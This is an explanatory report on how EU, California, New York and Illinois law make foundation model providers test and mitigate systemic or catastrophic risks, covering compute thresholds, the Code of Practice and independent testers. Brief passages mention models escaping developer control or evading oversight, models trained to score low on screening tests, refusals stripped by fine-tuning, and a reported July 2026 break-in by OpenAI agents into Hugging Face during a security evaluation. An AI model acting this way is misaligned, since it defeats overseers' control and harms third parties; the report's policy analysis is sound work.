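# Duties of Foundation Model Providers to Test and Mitigate Systemic Risks, and the Role of Independent Experts

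## The duties, the companies that carry them and the people who test

Since August 2025, the European Union has required the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models to test those models for large-scale harms, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California has had a partly overlapping law in effect since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws are based on the idea that a company that trains a powerful model has its own responsibility to the public, whatever other companies later build on the model. The laws differ in how far the company may check its own work, and therefore in when it must involve independent experts.

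### From one model to thousands of products

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on very broad data so that it can handle many kinds of task. An early and famous example is GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. California's statute, listed in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and adds that others can build the model into a variety of products. In practice, the two terms cover nearly the same models.

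The provider, which the US laws call a "frontier developer", is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, whether for a fee or for free. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is a downstream provider. Often its software sends text to the provider's servers and gets an answer back, so the company never holds the model itself. Thousands of products can use the same model this way at once. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model.

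*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes a hypothetical supply chain. OpenAI trains GPT-4 at a cost of more than $100 million. A European software firm builds GPT-4 into a tool that handles job applications, perhaps with components from other suppliers, and sells it. A city buys the tool to automate its hiring. The chain ends with a person applying for a job at the city hall.

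The applicant deals with the city and may never have heard of the software firm. The software firm can see GPT-4's answers but not its training data. If that data is biased (the post's example is language, since more than 60% of websites are in English), the bias can appear in the hiring tool and in every other product that runs on GPT-4.

### Why rules about use were not enough

When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it followed EU product safety law, which grades a product by its intended purpose, an approach that works well for products such as toasters and toys. The draft banned a few uses of AI and attached duties to others that it listed as high-risk, such as hiring. The final Act keeps these use-based rules, but the duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

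A foundation model has no single intended purpose, so it fell outside the draft. The duties would have applied to the first company to give the model a purpose, which in the example is the software firm. That firm could have been fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover for design choices OpenAI made before the firm became a customer, while OpenAI would have had no duties. The European Parliament responded in 2023 with separate duties for the model's provider, and the final Act kept the principle. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the rules for models apply regardless of use, unlike the rules for AI systems, which depend on the context of use.

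Fairness to small firms is one argument for upstream duties, but the practical argument seems stronger. A firm that sells hiring software has no reason to test whether the model it uses could help someone make a biological weapon, and it probably has no biologist to do so. If it did test and the result was alarming, it could block such questions in its own tool, but the person asking them would move on to one of the thousands of other products that use the same model. The provider can train the model to refuse or screen requests on its own servers, which fixes the problem in every product that uses those servers. Only the provider can guard the original weights against theft. Some harms could also happen before there is any product. California's law covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, including a model that gets around the company's oversight, and in that case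 there is no downstream company to carry a duty.

The opposing view starts from the fact that a model on a server harms nobody until someone puts it to use. The same skill at writing persuasive letters serves a charity and a fraudster. Whoever deploys the model knows who the users are, which tools the software can reach and whether a person looks at the output before anything happens. The provider knows little of this. So the duty should sit with the deployer, the argument goes, and a provider that has to answer for every conceivable use will either cripple the model for everyone or keep it off the market. Small developers would feel this most. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that new rules should not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source projects, though that is an argument for exempting small developers and not for moving the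 duty to deployers.)

The laws partly account for the influence of people other than the developer. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists conditions of misuse and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk, and deployers affect both. New York's law does not stop a developer from arguing that someone else was responsible for a harm. The Commission said an important question for the Act's Code of Practice is which measures belong in the model and which in the finished system.

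Whether the duty to test should fall on the provider or the deployer probably depends on whether a tester needs to know the setting to recognise the harm. Whether a city's hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly depends on the job, the instructions the software firm wrote and how the city uses the ranking, so a test of the model alone would reveal only part of the problem. The setting hardly matters for weapons assistance. Relying on the deployer is also a weak safeguard in that case, because the deployer may be the wrongdoer, and a duty to take care does little to restrain somebody who intends the harm. Publishing the weights makes this problem worse, because downstream users can strip out safeguards more easily once they hold the model. The Commission therefore expects that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open release.

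EU law places duties on both the software firm and the model provider. The firm is responsible for its hiring tool, and the provider must give it the information it needs to meet that responsibility. Providers have heavier duties only for large-scale risks from the most capable models, which the laws identify mainly by the computing power used to train them.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

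Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions, all of which must be met. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, roughly the abilities of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies from the provider to the user.

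The range of systemic risks is broad. Recital 110 mentions major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. It is less clear what the first condition, that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities, excludes. Weaker models also produce biased text, so a provider could argue that bias does not meet this condition.

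The American term is "catastrophic risk", and it is much narrower. California's definition reappears almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (developing it, storing it, using it or deploying it) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: at least 51 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

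- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statutes exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from sources other than foundation models. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

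The American definition requires the threshold to be met in a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each, a court might therefore find no catastrophic risk, even though the losses would total $2 billion. Large-scale election disinformation would also fall outside the definition, unless it led to deaths or damage on the required scale through one of the three routes. Both cases could count as systemic risks in Europe. An advantage of the narrow definition is that a company can tell fairly well what it has to look for.

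### What Article 55 requires

A provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties under Article 55, on top of the paperwork that the Act requires for general-purpose models generally:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
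2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

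The second duty applies even before a model reaches the market. The Act generally does not cover research and development until then, but because Article 55 names risks from development, the Commission expects talks with providers to begin early in that phase.

Article 55 leaves most of its important terms open. It does not settle what counts as adequate security or how much risk may remain after mitigation. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. A provider that signs the Code commits to writing a safety framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses and mitigates severe risks and decides whether to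 proceed. Before releasing a model, it also sends the AI Office a Model Report on what it tested, what it found and why it judged the risk acceptable.

Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. The closest guidance is in recital 114, which appears in full in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The recital calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, including, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties by themselves. Even on a generous reading, the "or" lets a provider argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

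### Evaluation, elicitation and mitigation

A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do or what effects it has. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists methods including question sets, standard benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much the model improves people's performance on a task.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt may succeed when testers give it software tools and more computing time. When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. The Code tells signatories to allow for this when they set their safety margins.

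A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk. AI mitigations are partial and, like a childproof cap, stop some people more reliably than others. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, release a model to a few users before the rest, and restrict access to its weights.

### Who does the checking

If a provider announces that its new model will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus, four kinds of checker might examine that claim, each looking at something different.

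The provider's own team usually tests a model first. It knows how colleagues trained the model and can test early versions that have no safeguards yet, but it also faces pressure to meet the company's launch date. An independent external evaluator doesn't face that pressure if it has no financial or other tie to the company, but it can test only what the provider lets it access.

An auditor examines the company and does not need access to the model. It would read the safety framework and check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people saw the results before launch. A company with a dangerous model can pass such an audit if its framework promised only weak tests.

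The European Commission, as the public authority, can compel providers in ways the others cannot. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model for evaluations, require mitigations, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn. It says technical talks with providers are its first choice, and it keeps these powers for cases where talks are not enough.

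The American laws rely on what developers report about themselves. California and New York require a large developer to publish a framework, follow it, describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none did. An earlier version of California's bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to let a "nascent industry" of AI auditors grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted text does not require an audit. Illinois does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes in its comparison of the three states.

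The start dates below for state laws come from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Start date | Who enforces it | Must outsiders be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Not under the Act's own text; signatories of the Code of Practice commit to give outside evaluators access, with exceptions |
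| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | No, but large developers must describe and disclose their use of third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General brings penalty cases; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law | No, with the same disclosures as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General brings penalty cases; the state emergency management agency administers the law | Yes, a yearly independent audit of large developers; no compulsory outside test of the model |

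## Deciding which models and providers are covered

A law on dangerous models has to identify them before anyone has tested them, so the EU, California, New York and Illinois use a proxy that a company can calculate in advance, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The three states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. They also reserve their heaviest duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU has no revenue test for these duties, but the Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold as having systemic risk.

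### Counting the operations

A standard estimate needs only two facts about a model: the number of parameters (another word for its weights) and the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token, the computer first runs the text forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. So:

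training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the EU presumption applies. The model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold, which is about three times the result.

California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year. The criteria for that review, reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, make a good checklist for any test of which models and providers are covered: whether developers can know before training if the law applies, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two. Companies book computing capacity long before a training run begins, and a run at the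 EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission, so nobody crosses it by accident. Verification is harder, because outsiders can estimate the total compute only if the provider has published the parameter and token counts.

The bigger problem is that training compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that China's DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so the compute estimate has to use the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet the model roughly matched the best American models of its day on many benchmarks. None of the compute thresholds now in force would have covered it, even if it had also been good at designing pathogens.

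Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. After the main training run, the provider has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to favour those that scored well. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six more. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates and trains on 5 trillion tokens, this adds 8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 5.2 × 10²⁵. After about 20 trillion such tokens, the model would cross the American threshold too.

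Both laws count the computation used for this work. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, and California's statute names reinforcement learning. But the simple formula leaves this computation out, and a provider may not know at the start how long the work will continue. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer a question, although a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems.

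Distillation lowers the count. A developer has a large "teacher" model write training text for a small "student", which picks up much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Recital 111 also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote all the text, that adds 8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which alone would put the student far over the threshold. California's statute does not mention synthetic data.

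### The revenue test

Under state law, a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Connecticut has adopted both the revenue and compute thresholds for its whistleblower rules. The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, and it is easy to apply because accountants already calculate the figure. A smaller developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute still has some duties. According to the National Law Review, it becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run, and it must, for example, publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model.

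But revenue has little to do with danger. Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model with well over 10²⁶ operations and has no revenue until it starts selling access in March 2027. Even if it earns $2 billion that year, it counts as large only from January 2028. For most of 2027, it can offer one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a safety framework.

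It is also unclear which companies the test protects at present. If a training run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros, a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times larger, costs hundreds of millions at the same prices. A company that can spend that much can afford to write a framework. The exemption will matter more once runs of that size become cheap.

A company can meet both tests and still cause an incident that the law does not cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the hack. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so the size test cannot explain why. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic harm is a more likely reason.

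### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the EU threshold or of learning that it will meet it. The second trigger usually comes first. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross 10²⁵ operations a little over a quarter of the way through its main training run, but its provider would have known the outcome when it settled the size of the model and the data. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice then has four weeks from notification to confirm its safety framework, and must in any case do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. (A model that stays inside the company may count as well, as Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues.)

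Under Article 52, a provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The provider might argue that most of the model's computation went to video and that the model is poor at science and programming. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. The article does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission decides. How readily the Commission accepts such arguments matters a great deal, because the EU's low threshold is tolerable only if harmless models can leave the class.

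The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, according to the text of Article 51 published by Prighter, a compliance firm. The criteria in Annex XIII include test results, access to tools, the number of parameters and the number of users. Under one criterion, the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Six months after designation, a provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

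Designation by the Commission is the only one of the three tests that could have reached a model like DeepSeek-V3 or a capable model distilled from another, and the state laws have no counterpart to it. However, the Commission needs evidence about a model before designating it, and the best evidence comes from the kind of testing that an undesignated provider has no duty to do. User counts build up only after release. If the weights have been published, designation may then come too late, since nobody can recall the copies. Companies also dislike being unable to calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate their models.

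### Open weights and modified models

Under the Act, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities and downstream companies. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The provider of an open model trained with 11 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations therefore has all the duties that apply to a closed model, while 9 × 10²⁴ operations would leave the exemption in place. The state thresholds depend on computation and revenue, regardless of the licence.

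Companies that modify someone else's model are a harder case because there are so many of them. Under recital 109, a modifier's duties should cover only the modification, and the Commission has said that the systemic-risk duties should apply to modifiers only in clearly specified cases. Under a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of legal documents uses 2.4 × 10²² operations, which is less than 0.1% of the original total and far below the threshold.

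The one-third rule sensibly exempts the law firm's supplier, but it also exempts the modification that should worry a regulator most, because stripping the refusals out of an open model takes very little fine-tuning. The rule is meant to identify new models, not dangerous ones.

California counts the compute used for the original training run and for later changes that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means a small firm could become a frontier developer by briefly fine-tuning another company's 10²⁶-operation model, which the legislature probably did not intend.

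### Five to fifteen providers, hundreds of models

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that too many models would be covered. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they wrote that they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of systemic-risk models. They said the 10²⁵ threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed, but that by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

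The model in the worked example shows what they feared. It is nearly the same size as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best models available then, but by late 2026 it is far behind. If a company trained an equivalent today to translate public documents, the new model would add almost nothing to what a criminal can already download. The company would still have to notify the Commission, and then either convince it that the duties should not apply or carry out adversarial testing, assess risks and report incidents for a model with no capabilities specific to frontier models.

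The chairs suggested four remedies:

- raise or otherwise update the threshold;
- create a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption;
- explore thresholds based on something other than computation, such as capabilities;
- publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

Raising the compute threshold is the simplest fix, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. Article 51 of the AI Act (text at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. More efficient hardware makes 10²⁵ operations affordable for ordinary companies, which favours a higher threshold, while better algorithms get more capability out of each operation,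 which favours a lower one.

A capability threshold measures the right thing, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty to test it applies. A short standard screening test might solve this problem, provided developers cannot train their models to score low on it. Enforcement priorities could be the fastest option to introduce, but they would leave the legal duty in place, and a company's lawyers may hesitate to rely on a regulator's stated intention not to enforce it.

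Of the four options, a low threshold with a fast way for providers to be exempted looks best. It would mean some paperwork for the translation company, whereas a high threshold with no way to add models below it could miss a dangerous model altogether. This holds only while the Commission has enough staff to handle the exemption requests, and hundreds of requests would strain that capacity.

The same dispute has arisen in the United States, where in October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, which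 is close to the chairs' view of the European duties.

The Commission has been slow to update the rules on which models are covered. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but put the criteria for systemic risk among matters that could wait. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission does not seem to have replaced its July 2025 guidelines.

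The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments that delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, did not change which models are covered either. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, so the tests of coverage and the duties to evaluate, mitigate and report remain. The Commission can still change the threshold, but the Parliament or the Council can veto a change within three months.

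The Omnibus slightly changed the standing of the Code of Practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU through a formal act of approval, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

California's threshold is slower to change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the law let the Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation, but the final version lets the Department of Technology only recommend changes, which the Legislature must then pass. Developers can therefore plan around the 10²⁶ threshold with some confidence, but a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous could remain uncovered until the Legislature acts.

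## Choosing how to write the duty into law

Once lawmakers have decided which providers a law covers, they have to decide what those providers must do. They have tried or considered four approaches. They can state a goal, such as reducing foreseeable risks, and leave the method to the company. They can state the goal and have a separate code set out a method. They can require each company to publish its own safety framework and penalise companies that don't follow theirs. Or they can forbid release until an outside body approves the model.

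In a hypothetical case, a provider uses 200 multiple-choice questions to test whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The model scores poorly, and the provider releases it. Months later, outside biologists give the same model search tools and more time, and it provides instructions for laboratory steps that the questions didn't cover. Whether the provider broke the law depends largely on which of the four designs the lawmakers chose.

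### An open goal: Article 28b

The European Parliament wrote an open-ended goal into its version of the AI Act in June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Article 28b of that version covered every foundation model, whatever its size and whether or not its weights were open. Before release, the provider had to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not remove. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity.

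The article mentions independent experts twice, both times after the words "such as". For the risk duty, the provider had to use "appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts", so a provider that used only its own staff could have argued that it had picked a different appropriate method. A draft from April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, required the experts. It also required providers to run random checks on their business customers and collect copies of their identity documents. By June, the customer checks had been removed and involving experts had become only an example.

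Oddly, lobbyists on both sides read the clause as making independent experts compulsory. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) criticized a "strict and blanket requirement" and asked the negotiators to delete it, because there were too few auditors and nobody knew who would qualify as independent. Microsoft had already promised to arrange expert access to its own most capable future models. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) also saw that independence was undefined, but it welcomed the clause. It expected a "performative check-box exercise" unless the law set criteria for independence and for what the experts would do.

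In the bioweapon case, a regulator enforcing Article 28b would have had to prove that a quiz was not an "appropriate" method, which would have been hard if other companies were also using quizzes. The regulator could easily have caught a provider that ran no tests.

Microsoft also asked for "reasonably foreseeable" risks to be changed to "identified" risks, which would have made proof even harder. It argued that only the deployer can foresee many specific uses, which is a fair point about hiring tools. But under that wording, a provider that looked less carefully for risks would have had fewer to deal with.

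The open wording also made the cost hard to predict. The law firm Fieldfisher, in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, thought that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had been in force. A ten-person company would have had the same duties as Google but far less money to pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate".

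### Google's objection and the reply

In an October 2023 note, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued against prescribing methods in the law because any tools and methodologies written into it would already be out of date. It said that red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing, had no settled standards on how much access testers should get, what they should look for or how they should disclose what they found. Qualified testers were also scarce, so the same few people might see the secrets of several competitors. Google called it unworkable to require external testing regardless of identified risk. It wanted the Act to state the objective and leave the evaluations to voluntary codes, with companies assessing themselves and regulators able to check.

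The objection to letting a company pick its own test is that this gives it a large say in the result. Mozilla noted that developers often write the benchmarks for their own models, and wanted experts without industry ties to help the AI Office prepare guidance. Google's comparison with car crash tests also weakens its case. Crash tests are informative because every manufacturer faces the same barrier at the same speed. EU product safety law, which Google cited as a model of self-assessment, requires outside assessment for many riskier products, including most medical devices above the lowest risk class.

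Google was right that a statute is a bad place to specify the details of a test method, since amending one takes years. That is a reason to put the method in a document that is quick to update, but not a reason to make it optional.

### From Article 28b to Article 55

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed a code of conduct instead, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported. Parliament insisted on rules in the Act itself. One compromise text would have brought in qualified external red teams and let the Commission impose sanctions, according to the law firm Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*.

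The text closest to the final law came from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, on 28 November. The presidency described the text's obligations as "very limited". The text set some duties for all general-purpose models and others for those with systemic risk, and it let providers prove compliance through an approved code or "alternative adequate means".

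| Text | Who has to evaluate | Independent experts | Yardstick for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of April 2023 | All foundation model providers | Required | Takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation model providers | One example of an appropriate method | The same |
| Council presidency, November 2023 | All general-purpose model providers | Absent from the duties | Standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" |
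| Article 55, 2024 | Only providers of models with systemic risk | Absent from the article; an option in recital 114 | The same, plus adversarial testing |

The final article is narrower than the presidency's draft because it exempts most providers from evaluation. It is stricter for the few that remain, which must also carry out adversarial testing and assess risks that arise during development. It drops Parliament's demand that models reach appropriate levels of interpretability and corrigibility, which would have worked poorly as a legal test because nobody in 2023 could have said what level was appropriate.

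### What "state of the art" requires

"State of the art" refers to the best methods that exist when the provider has to comply, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without an amendment to the law. Suppose researchers publish evidence in May that models with search tools can do things that quizzes do not detect. A provider that releases a model in October could hardly rely on a quiz, even though Article 55 has not changed. In the bioweapon case, the regulator would therefore ask what good testers were doing at the time, which is easier to answer than whether a quiz was "appropriate".

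The phrase can set a higher or lower bar, depending on how lawyers read it. German technical law, for instance, has three standards. The lowest, "generally accepted rules of technology", covers what most practitioners already do. The "state of the art" includes advanced methods that work in practice but are not yet widespread. The strictest, the "state of science and technology", requires whatever the latest research shows to be necessary, even if it is barely feasible.

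Article 28b's "generally acknowledged state of the art" was a standard towards the lower end of the range. Article 55 leaves out "generally acknowledged". The omission looks deliberate, because the Council of the European Union's November draft used both versions in a single article, the shorter one for evaluating models and the longer one for marking AI-generated content. So a provider probably cannot defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors use it too. The Code of Practice's glossary likewise treats best practice as what providers accept at a given time, and the state of the art as something beyond that.

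Several things remain vague:

- Article 55 asks for protocols that are both standardised and state of the art, but a new method is rarely standardised, because agreeing a standard takes years.
- The best method may exist only inside one laboratory. A competitor can hardly match a test it has never seen, although the laboratory that invented it would struggle to explain why it did not use it.
- The best test may need thirty biologists for a month. Article 55 does not mention cost, though a small provider could appeal to the general EU principle of proportionality.
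- For some risks the best method is poor. A provider can use it, comply with the evaluation duty and still know little about its model.

The last problem is the most serious, since no wording can make a provider use a test that doesn't exist. The separate duty to assess and mitigate risks helps a little, because it gives providers a reason to add safeguards when they know their best test is weak.

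### A goal with a code: the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice has a legal status somewhere between a recommendation and a rule. Under Article 55, as reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, providers may rely on the Code for now, but only a formal EU standard will bring a "presumption of conformity". This means the regulator must treat a company that meets the standard as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

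According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether providers that sign the Code follow it, and it places more trust in them. It also promised to treat early gaps as good-faith delays, because some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time. Signatories can leave at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

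For the provider with the quiz, signing would make a breach easier to prove, because the Code's testing rules are much more specific than Article 55. But parts of the Code still need a lot of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to read just one of the safety chapter's ten commitments. Commitment 8 tells signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". A regulator can easily establish that a company put nobody in charge of assurance, but would find it harder to prove that its culture is unhealthy.

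The European Commission announced 26 signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, its list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, and one, xAI, that had signed a single chapter. China's DeepSeek is not on the list. Most signatories have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter is irrelevant to them and the number of signatories matters less than it seems.

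xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), so it must show by other means that it meets those duties. Meta refused altogether. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

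A company that does not sign the Code still has the duty, and it has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about them.

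This gives Kaplan's complaint some force. The Code has become the starting point for every company, including those that never signed it. If a measure in the Code goes beyond the Act, a company that never signed may still have to explain why it left the measure out. The company can answer that the Act does not require the measure, and the EU's courts could settle the point.

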